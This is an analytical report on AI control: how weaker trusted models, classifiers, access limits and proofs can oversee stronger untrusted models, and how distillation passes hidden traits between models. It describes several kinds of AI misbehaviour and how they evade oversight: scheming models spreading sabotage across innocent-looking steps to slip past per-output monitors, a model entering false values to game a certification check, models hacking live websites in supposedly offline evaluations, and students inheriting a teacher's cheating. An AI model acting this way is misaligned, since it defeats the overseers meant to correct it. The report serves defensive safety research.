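These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different levels of capability. An AI could do what an ordinary person can without being much use as a frontier researcher, so Legg's milestone could be reached on schedule with little effect on the speed of progress. Patel's forecast is more relevant to the gap, because AI that matches the best researchers could speed up the development of its successors. Erdil doubts a still more extreme outcome.

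### How long before the gap is too large?

A simple model can combine the size of the gap with its rate of growth:

time left = (tolerable gap − present gap) ÷ (frontier growth − trusted growth)

The tolerable gap is the largest gap at which a lab's safety plan still works. Frontier growth is how fast the strongest model improves, and trusted growth is how fast the strongest trusted model improves.

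Suppose the tolerable gap is 15 index points, the present gap is 5, the frontier rises by 14 points a year and trusted models rise by 7. The gap then grows by 7 points a year, so the lab has about 17 months before it reaches 15. Only the 14 comes from measurements, and the other three inputs are illustrative. The 15 points is not an established safe limit, because Engels and colleagues measured their gaps in Chatbot Arena ratings, which do not convert into points on Epoch's index, and because the tolerable gap would differ from one plan to another.

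Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption | Remaining gap ÷ yearly growth of the gap | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 ÷ 7 | 17 months |
| Frontier growth doubles | 10 ÷ 21 | 5.7 months |
| Frontier and trusted growth both double | 10 ÷ 14 | 8.6 months |
| Trusted models stop improving | 10 ÷ 14 | 8.6 months |
| The present gap is 10.5 points | 4.5 ÷ 7 | 7.7 months |
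| The frontier suddenly jumps 8 points | 2 ÷ 7 | 3.4 months |

Doubling frontier growth cuts the time left to a third, because the gap then grows by 21 points a year instead of 7. If trusted models also improve twice as fast, the time left still halves. An 8-point jump, equal to about seven months of ordinary progress, shortens the time left more than either change.

Growth might also accelerate gradually. If the frontier starts out improving by 14 points a year and that rate doubles every year, while trusted models keep improving by 7 points a year, the gap reaches 15 points after about 10 months.

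The most doubtful input may be the growth rate of trusted models. They have improved quickly in the past, but if Anthropic's claim is right, this was because even the strongest models were too weak to scheme and so could be trusted. Once the frontier passes that level, trusted growth falls to zero unless developers find another reason to trust strong models or improve weak models specifically at oversight. A lab's gap could then start growing from zero at the full 14 points a year and reach 15 points in about 13 months.

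The timing of any acceleration also matters. Seventeen months from December 2026 would end in May 2028. If frontier growth did not double until the start of 2028, the end of the period in Legg's forecast, most of that time would already have passed, and the total would fall to about 14 months. On these numbers, uncertainty about the present gap matters more than the disagreement between Legg and Erdil, because starting with a gap of 10.5 points instead of 5 would shorten the lab's time by more than nine months.

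Labs and reviewers also learn the size of the gap late. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on November 5, nearly four months after the date the report covered. By then, Anthropic had released several newer models, and at the usual rate the frontier would have gained about 4 points.

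## Can distillation or specialised training bring a trusted model closer?

A lab will want a stronger trusted model if the capability gap between its trusted and untrusted models is growing. But if it trusts a model only because the model is weak, making that model more capable gives the lab less reason to trust it. The training therefore has to improve the model's ability to check the untrusted model's work and little else.

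How far the lab can go depends on how much the training improves scheming along with checking. Call the model's headroom the amount by which its ability to scheme could rise before tests stopped showing that it was too weak. Then

largest safe gain in checking = headroom × (gain in checking ÷ gain in scheming ability)

Suppose a trusted model's scheming ability can rise by 10 points before the model no longer counts as trusted. General training that improves checking and scheming equally would allow a 10-point gain in checking, while specialised training that improves checking four times as fast as scheming would allow a 40-point gain. These numbers are illustrative, because researchers who train critics usually measure the gain in checking but not in scheming ability.

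Some of the gain from specialised training probably carries over to other abilities. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a small model that practised both writing code and judging whether code was correct. It scored 4.0 points higher on logical reasoning than a model that had only practised writing code, and 6.1 points higher than before the training. Logical reasoning is one of the abilities a model would need to scheme. But a model that practised only judging did worse than one that practised only coding, so a model trained only as a critic may gain less general ability than one trained to do both.

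A lab would therefore have to repeat its tests for scheming ability after each round of training, even if the training covered only checking.

### What distillation does

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many questions and the student learns to produce the same answers. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. These contain more information than the chosen word alone, for example that the teacher gave "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 6%. In a third version, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

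Student models are usually smaller than their teachers and so cheaper to run. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), developers often get better results by starting the student from parameters derived from the teacher's.

A lab could distil its strongest model into a small overseer that has some of the strong model's knowledge and costs much less to run. But the overseer would be learning from the model it is supposed to check, and might pick up that model's faults. This was also the worry about using OpenAI's small models as monitors.

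### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up traits that have nothing to do with what it is studying, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and repeated it:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
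3. Throw away any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining responses, without telling it anything about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says that it likes cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open-weight models. Students also became misaligned after training on harmless-looking numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

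The effect can be very large, but it depends on details that seem irrelevant. Nief and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when its instructions called it Qwen, and in up to 97.9% when they called it ChatGPT. The effect mostly disappeared if the instructions during testing differed from those during training.

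A short calculation shows why sharing a base model matters. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that a small change d to those parameters gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

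dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which cannot be negative. So whatever the training data are about, the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. If the two models start from different parameters, J is different for each and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands.

Early tests on unrelated models fitted this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen model families. For instance, a Qwen student that learned from an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

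But a much larger set of experiments found some transfer between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers generated by teachers and compared them with control students that had learned from an unaltered model. The table shows their results for teachers and students from the Pythia family, except in the last row, which pairs Pythia with OLMo.

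| How teacher and student are related | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

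Even the last row is well beyond chance, with 774 students beating every control. Chance alone would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. Effects this small would be easy to miss in a test of three animals.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's parameters unchanged and learning a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues found it with full training, so avoiding LoRA does not reliably prevent it.

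More worrying traits than a fondness for wolves can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this in students that shared a base model with their teachers. One student, trained on number lists from a teacher that always tried to cheat at a chess task, tried to cheat in 58.3% of its own games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student had seen neither names nor French in training, but answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for those with men's names. It matters that a student can pick up a conditional rule, even if only partly, because a schemer's behaviour would also depend on its circumstances.

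Distillation can also transfer abilities through unrelated training data. A student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. So distillation could make an overseer more capable in ways its developers did not intend and would not think to test.

### Traits that pass through correct answers

A lab that wanted a better overseer would distil useful work rather than lists of numbers. Tang and Yen (2026) tested something closer to this in *Imprinting*. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people when this helped it do its job, and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, then trained smaller models on one set or the other.

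The students got better at answering questions and also picked up their teacher's caution or recklessness about harm. In a test that made them choose between a business goal and people's safety, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the reckless one. The gap was about 23 points for a student from a different company, IBM's Granite. The gap was smaller when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and almost zero for Granite.

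Ordinary safety tests would not have revealed the problem. On tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, the reckless teacher did about as well as the original model, and its students were not consistently worse than the other students.

Tang and Yen also tried to remove the effect. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate it. Later training in safer choices made the reckless teacher's student more cautious, but still less cautious than a student of the original model. The most effective method was to leave out the roughly 2% of words at which the two teachers would have diverged, which cut the gap from 28 to 20 points for Qwen and from 23 to 10 for Granite. A lab could not easily use this method, because it requires a second version of the teacher with the opposite attitude.

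A misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment just by scoring a student's work. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found this in students that wrote all their own training text, and the effect was stronger than when students copied the teacher's text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report the same kind of transfer from an AI judge to a model that learns from its scores. Using the strongest model to score an overseer's training outputs could therefore be as risky as having it write the training text.

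These findings mean that whether a lab can trust an overseer depends partly on how it was trained and which model taught it, because a fault can pass from teacher to student even when the lab has checked every line of the training data. Distilling from a teacher that the lab already trusts would be safer, and Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could make misaligned students behave well again. But a teacher that the lab trusts because it is weak has less capability to pass on.

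### A strong overseer with some abilities removed

A lab could also start with a strong model and remove the abilities the model would need to scheme. Researchers call removing abilities unlearning. The usual methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more durable way to remove a capability. The researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, used standard methods to suppress its Korean, and then distilled it into a network with random starting parameters. The new model learned English but little Korean. When they then trained it on Korean, it learned the language much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model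 that could also add and subtract.

In another experiment, researchers trained the original bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. It still relearned Korean quickly, so its outputs alone did not show that the ability had gone.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

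damaged parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, the model is unchanged. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old network is left. Larger values of α made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more compute. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. Developers also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering would have required labelling all of it.

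In a more realistic test, the researchers removed knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. They suspect the score fell because they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015% as much as its original training used.

If this worked on a frontier model, it would offer a new version of trust by incapacity, in which the overseer could be nearly as capable as the model it checked and still be unable to scheme. There are several reasons to doubt it would be that simple.

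The ability to deceive may be harder to separate from the ability to detect deception than Korean is from English. An overseer that cannot work out how a saboteur would hide a flaw may not know where to look for it. A capable model that has lost its knowledge of deception might also reason its way back to it, just as someone who has forgotten multiplication but can still add can work out 6 × 7. The experiments tested whether further training restored an ability, but not whether reasoning could.

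Distillation might also remove the ability to scheme but preserve a bad disposition. The subliminal learning results suggest that this is more likely if the student keeps many of its teacher's parameters, as it does when α is small. Starting from a completely new network should make both the ability and the disposition less likely to survive, but for a frontier model it would take a large fraction of the original training compute.

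### Critics and code reviewers

Training a weak model for one narrow job is much cheaper. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to guide larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic read what the agent had done, pointed out mistakes such as repeating a failed command, and suggested a direction without writing any code.

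The researchers first trained the critics to imitate advice from Claude Opus 4.6. For the smaller critic, they then generated ten pieces of advice at a time, had a judge pick the best and worst, and trained the critic to prefer the best. The table shows how many of 500 real software problems some of the agents solved with the smaller critic.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
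|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |

The trained critic beat the untrained one by 4 to 18 points across all six agents tested. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with an untrained critic than with none. Part of the improvement was very basic. The untrained 8-billion-parameter critic followed the required format in only 43.4% of its responses, and 19.3% of them contained made-up commands. After training on Opus's advice, it followed the format in 85.8% of its responses and made up no commands.

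Although the critic is an extra model to run, adding the larger trained critic cut one agent's average cost from $0.08 to $0.03 per problem because the agent needed fewer steps. Using Opus 4.6 as the critic raised Qwen3-32B's success rate to 26.8%, but also raised the cost from $0.05 to $0.28 per problem. Small critics therefore provided some of the benefit of a strong one for much less money.

Gandhi and colleagues measured whether critics helped agents that were trying to succeed, which is easier than catching an agent that is deliberately failing. Their critics also learned from a much stronger model, Opus 4.6. That may be acceptable if the lab trusts Opus 4.6, but using the same method with an untrusted teacher would risk passing the teacher's traits to the critics.

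Training on real errors does not require a stronger teacher, as long as there is another way to find the errors. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a critic whose training relied on running the code. The critic reduced remaining errors in all seven categories of bug, including by 34% for mistakes in using outside software and by 28% for crashes, both of which running a program tends to expose. The method needs an executable test for every training problem, so it would not work for a safety argument or a research plan.

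OpenAI trained a code reviewer that can search the whole codebase and run programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that human raters found fewer incorrect or unimportant comments from this reviewer than from the general model GPT-5. The trained reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent lead to a correction 46% of the time, compared with 53% for changes written by people.

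Their aim was to make comments with the highest value on this measure:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug would waste five hours, checking a reviewer's comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves two hours on average. One with a 5% chance wastes about half an hour, so an ordinary reviewer shouldn't post it. But if the problem might be sabotage that lets a misaligned model escape, the harm avoided is vastly greater, and even a 5% suspicion is worth raising. OpenAI knowingly accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs so that developers would keep using it. A lab that wanted to catch sabotage would have to accept more false alarms and need more staff to deal with them.

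OpenAI's reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code, so the dilemma about trust applies to it too. Its training shows that models get better at checking with practice, but a lab would have to train a weaker model the same way to get a trusted overseer.

### More time or more reviewers

An overseer can do better without any training if it has longer to think. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much reasoning their reviewer could do. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs even when it used a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. Extra reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. Cutting the reasoning hurt the reviewer's performance more on code written by a model than on code written by a person, which is a concern for labs that want to use less computation to check AI work.

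Several reviewers can also work together. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, tries to confirm them, and ranks them by severity. The share of code changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic started using the system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong.

A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so reviewing 1,000 changes a week would cost around $1 million a year. Anthropic compared the system with its previous practice, not with a single agent, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from using several agents. A low rate of false findings also does not measure how many bugs all the agents missed.

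### Small classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best measured example of weak models overseeing a strong one. They stop the strong model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a constitution, a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and used it to generate many training examples (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). This is much cheaper than having people write examples, and developers can update the classifiers by changing the rules.

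The first version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model it protected and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an implementation of that approach with three newer designs. The researchers paid testers to look for methods that got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions, and counted each such method as a serious failure.

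| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate checks of questions and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier passes suspicious cases to a better one | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe passes suspicious cases to a classifier, and the two decide together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

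The third design's two stages use about 43% of the compute needed to run the better classifier on everything. The first classifier needs about a third as much compute as the better one and passes on about 10% of cases, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The last design saves even more because a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, takes almost no compute to run. If the old design still added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the last design would add less than 1%.

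The failure rates are less certain than the costs. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the old design, and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. If the newest design were no better than the old one, they would have expected about 3.7 failures, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Even this result took an estimated 1,736 hours of people's time.

Combining different kinds of overseer worked best. The probe and a small classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did, and together they outperformed a more expensive pair of classifiers. For a lab with a fixed oversight budget, adding a second kind of overseer may be worth more than adding another copy of the first.

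These classifiers work despite a wide capability gap because their job is narrow. One based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, helps guard the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has to recognise certain kinds of forbidden content, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar piece of research is sound. The attackers in these tests were people trying to misuse the model, so the results do not show how well such classifiers would do against attacks by the model itself.

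Strict filters also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with unusually strict ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" switched a user to a weaker model, though the question soon worked normally. Even at the 0.05% refusal rate in the table, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500 of them.

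### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

An overseer trained on known mistakes may be little help with new kinds. Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics only on work in Python. On new Python problems, the larger critic helped two agents solve about 5 percentage points more than they did alone. On problems in nine other languages, the gain was 2 points. Those problems were also harder, and one agent's success rate still rose from 1.3% to 3.3%, so the training did teach the critic something general. But a new programming language is a smaller change from the training data than a form of sabotage that nobody has seen before.

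OpenAI's test of reasoning time used only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not show whether the reviewer was right when it raised a new problem. Someone would have to investigate each new finding, which takes a lot of work when the reviewer is good enough to notice things that people miss.

The classifiers illustrate the same problem. Anthropic's original tests of the first version were promising, but further testing found two kinds of weakness that those tests had missed. Developers could fix these because testers found them first. A lab that relies on a specially trained overseer should therefore reserve some kinds of fault for testing and never train the overseer on them. The overseer's score on those faults is better evidence of how well it will handle a new model than its score on faults it was trained on.

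### Training weak models as investigators

Most safeguards judge one output at a time, so a misaligned model could avoid them by spreading its sabotage over many steps that each look innocent. Catching it would take an overseer that looks for patterns across many records.

Suppose each of a model's records is 10% more likely if the model is a saboteur than if it is honest. One record is almost worthless as evidence, but a hundred independent records multiply the odds of sabotage by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. An overseer that judges each record separately would never raise an alarm, even if it judged each one perfectly. This calculation overstates the evidence, because an innocent habit could produce the same oddity in all hundred records.

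This seems a promising use for weak trusted models. Reading a thousand records takes patience and a good method, but each judgment may be fairly easy, and many copies could share the work. The earlier example of the automated auditor suggests that such investigators might do best as assistants to people at first.

Training investigators would take more staff time than training a classifier. Developers would need long sets of records that closely resemble the lab's real work, and they would have to plant sabotage in some of them to know which sets contain it. Running investigators also costs more. METR's $400,000 investigation of the OpenAI agents cost roughly $300 per transcript, compared with $15 to $25 for one of Anthropic's code reviews.

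The dilemma about trust is also most severe for investigators. An investigator has to understand how oversight works, what a saboteur might try, and which actions would attract attention. Developers test for much of the same knowledge when they check whether a model is too weak to scheme, so training an investigator could soon make it fail that test. Training a classifier to recognise forbidden chemistry carries less of this risk because it teaches the model little about deceiving its developers. A lab could reduce the risk by dividing the investigator's job, so that some models look for statistical oddities without learning how oversight works and people combine the results.

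### Are older models cheaper to run?

A model's cost depends much more on its size and on how efficiently the developer can run it than on its age or capability. Plans for trusted oversight often assume instead that the trusted model will be cheap because it is old and weak. GPT-4 costs more per unit of text than the GPT-5 models, though the even older GPT-3.5 might cost less. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning, which adds to their cost, but developers can turn this off.

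Anthropic's classifiers provide similar evidence. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 with one based on Haiku 4.5 and made the surrounding software more efficient, the cost fell to about a third of what it had been. Part of that saving came from the software, so it does not measure the difference between the models alone.

Computing may not be the largest cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $0.05 to run and a false alarm takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, so each false alarm costs $20. If an older model raises one more false alarm per 100 reviews, it adds an average of $0.20 to each review, four times the computing cost.

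The cheapest capable overseers are likely to be small new models, which are often distilled from large new ones that the lab does not trust. To get a cheap overseer without relying on an untrusted model, a lab could distil an older trusted model into a small, efficient network. The overseer would be no more capable than its teacher, but the lab could use more copies, more reasoning time or more specialised training on the same budget.

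## Can limits on the strong model make up for a weaker overseer?

A lab that cannot get a better overseer can make the overseer's job easier by limiting what the strong model can access. If the model has no password for the payroll system, nobody has to judge whether it would misuse one. Checking which passwords a model has does not get harder as the model becomes more capable, unlike judging its reasoning or intentions.

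A harmful action has to get past both the limit and the overseer:

chance that it succeeds = P(limit fails to stop it) × P(overseer misses it)

On the Elo scale, an overseer rated 200 points below the model it checks misses 76% of harmful attempts. If a limit on the model also stops 95% of them, only 3.8% succeed. Without the limit, the overseer would have to be rated about 560 points above the model to get the same result, so the limit is equivalent to raising the overseer's rating by about 760 points. This assumes that the overseer and the limit fail independently, but a scheming model would look for actions that get past both. A limit also helps only with the kind of harm it covers.

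| Limit | What the overseer no longer has to judge | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet | How the model's actions online would affect outsiders | Whether the connection is really closed |
| Narrow credentials | Whether the model would misuse systems it cannot log in to | Its work on the systems it can |
| Short tasks | Whether hundreds of steps add up to a hidden plan | Each result, and any notes the model leaves for the next task |
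| One subject | Work in every other field | Work in that field |
| Routing to a weaker model | The strong model's answers to the riskiest requests | Which requests are risky, and the weaker model's answers |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the work has the stated property | Whether it is the right property |

### Internet access and credentials

These limits are the easiest to check because they are computer settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to model weights or customer data. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic wants the test environment to connect only to the model, with the keys for that connection stored outside the environment.

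Someone still has to check that the limits are configured correctly. Anthropic's models hacked real websites during evaluations that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the model while it runs.

Finding such a mistake afterwards takes far more work. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The set included a further incident from January, which Anthropic did not find until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Claude found no other cases as serious.

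### Shorter tasks and narrower subjects

A model that starts each task with no memory of earlier tasks cannot carry a plan from one to the next unless it leaves itself notes. If it can't leave notes, an overseer can judge each result separately, without looking for a pattern across a week of work.

But a strong model is most useful on long tasks. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, worked largely by itself on a genomics project for more than a week. Split into one-hour tasks, that project would have had at least 168 parts, and a person or a model would have had to carry the results from each part to the next. If a weaker model carried them, the project might be limited to what that model could understand. If the strong model passed them on in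 notes, the overseer would have to understand the notes.

If a lab confines a strong model to one subject, it can use a specialist as the overseer, because the two need to be close in ability only in that subject. The simplest way to confine the model is to give it only the tools and data for that subject, though it still knows about others.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried to suppress a model's knowledge of chosen subjects, so that one model could offer different abilities to different users. They searched for settings that would do this for hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in a small Qwen model without reducing its knowledge of related subjects. On questions the search had not used, the suppression was at most half as strong as it had first appeared. In cybersecurity, the restricted model did better than the unrestricted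 one.

Combining restrictions generally kept the targeted abilities suppressed but could damage the model's other abilities, even when each restriction was harmless alone. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is 3 points above its score for the next best, and each restriction lowers the right answer's score by 2. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, but under both, the right answer falls 1 point behind. A lab therefore has to test every combination it plans to use.

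### Sending some requests to a weaker model

Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice, when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic designed this arrangement to stop people misusing the model, but it could also help a weak overseer. For requests that Opus 4.8 answers, the overseer only has to keep up with Opus 4.8.

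The average loss of ability seems small. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with this routing on, scored four points above Opus 4.8 on a general ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. If one request in 20 loses four points, the average loss is 0.2 points. The loss is very uneven, though. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have gained little from the stronger model.

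A lab can also adjust how strict a limit is as it learns from experience. In the system that Overman and Bayati tested with weaker overseers, the agent always has a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system gives each possible action a score and picks the highest:

score = value of the action to the agent − λ × the overseers' concern

Concern measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the default. They don't have to know what the agent should do, as long as they notice when an action departs from the safe option. After each action, the system updates λ:

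new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target rate)

Harm is 1 if the action did damage and 0 otherwise. With a target rate of 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. If the overseers are poor, λ settles at a high value and the agent does less useful work. The method suits frequent, minor harms that people soon discover, but it does not protect against a disaster that must not happen even once.

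### Proofs that a simple program can check

Machine-checked proof is the strongest case because the lab can refuse any work without a valid proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up when writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Until recently such proofs were too expensive for most software. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The ratio is about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

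In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

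The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed input to the libraries. They show that each program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Ordinary testing could never establish this, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes.

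The comparison with seL4 is a little unfair, because seL4's proof covers what the kernel does, which is much more than not crashing. A login program that accepts every password may never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs like this, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools are designed to detect.

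Choosing the right property to prove can be hard. Suppose a lab asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The lab also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Most people would notice this omission, but a weak overseer might miss a similar one in a specification hundreds of pages long. A misaligned model that helped write the specification could also leave a gap on purpose.

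A proof also depends on a mathematical description of the computer that runs the program, and its guarantee may not hold if the real machine behaves differently. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. In one case they discuss, the head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of Anthropic's software tools, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them does not show that the rest of the code is correct.

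People can sometimes write one specification for a whole family of tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project to translate material from Rocq to Lean, two languages for writing proofs. People defined a correct translation once, and software checked each translation against that definition. The human effort stays the same however many translations the AI produces. This approach suits tasks that share a definition of success, such as translating or speeding up existing code.

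### An outside engine with the final say

A similar arrangement can work for physical designs. In an experiment reported in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026), a language model proposed designs in five fields, including electronics, drone aerodynamics and drug formulation. An engine written in ordinary code, with no machine learning, then calculated whether each design satisfied the relevant equations. Only the engine could certify a design, and it could also determine that a goal was impossible or outside what it could check.

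The check's effectiveness depended heavily on its design. One goal was to confirm a quantity calculated from the given masses of two orbiting objects, but the stated value was wrong. In an earlier version of the check, the model supplied the masses, so it could enter a different pair that produced the requested value. The engine then certified a correct calculation about the wrong objects. This happened in 19 of 45 trials on goals of this kind.

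Vyas and Stoev fixed the problem by having the engine take the masses directly from the goal and calculate the answer itself. In 80 trials with impossible goals, the new version issued no false certificates. The trials used two unrelated models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and some included a deliberate fault in the engine. Eighty clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.7%. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the model has no way to enter the values that the engine certifies.

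The choice of model affected only how much useful work got done. With the engine, Gemini completed 44 of 50 achievable designs and Llama completed 33. Without it, Gemini produced valid designs for only 26. So a lab could switch to a stronger model and get more designs without needing a better overseer.

The guarantee covers only the engine's equations, so a drug formulation that satisfies them could still fail in a laboratory. In two of the five fields, a simple solver with no language model met all 14 of its targets. Where designs are this easy to check, a lab may not need a powerful model to produce them either.

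### What Anthropic's restrictions cost

Anthropic restricted its own work several times in 2026. Much of this concerned reinforcement learning environments, automatically scored tasks that a model practises on during training. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

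Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams stopped most new feature work. If each engineer spent two months on this, the total was 25 person-years, more than the seL4 proof took. After the summer's incidents, the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments were still out of use at the end of August.

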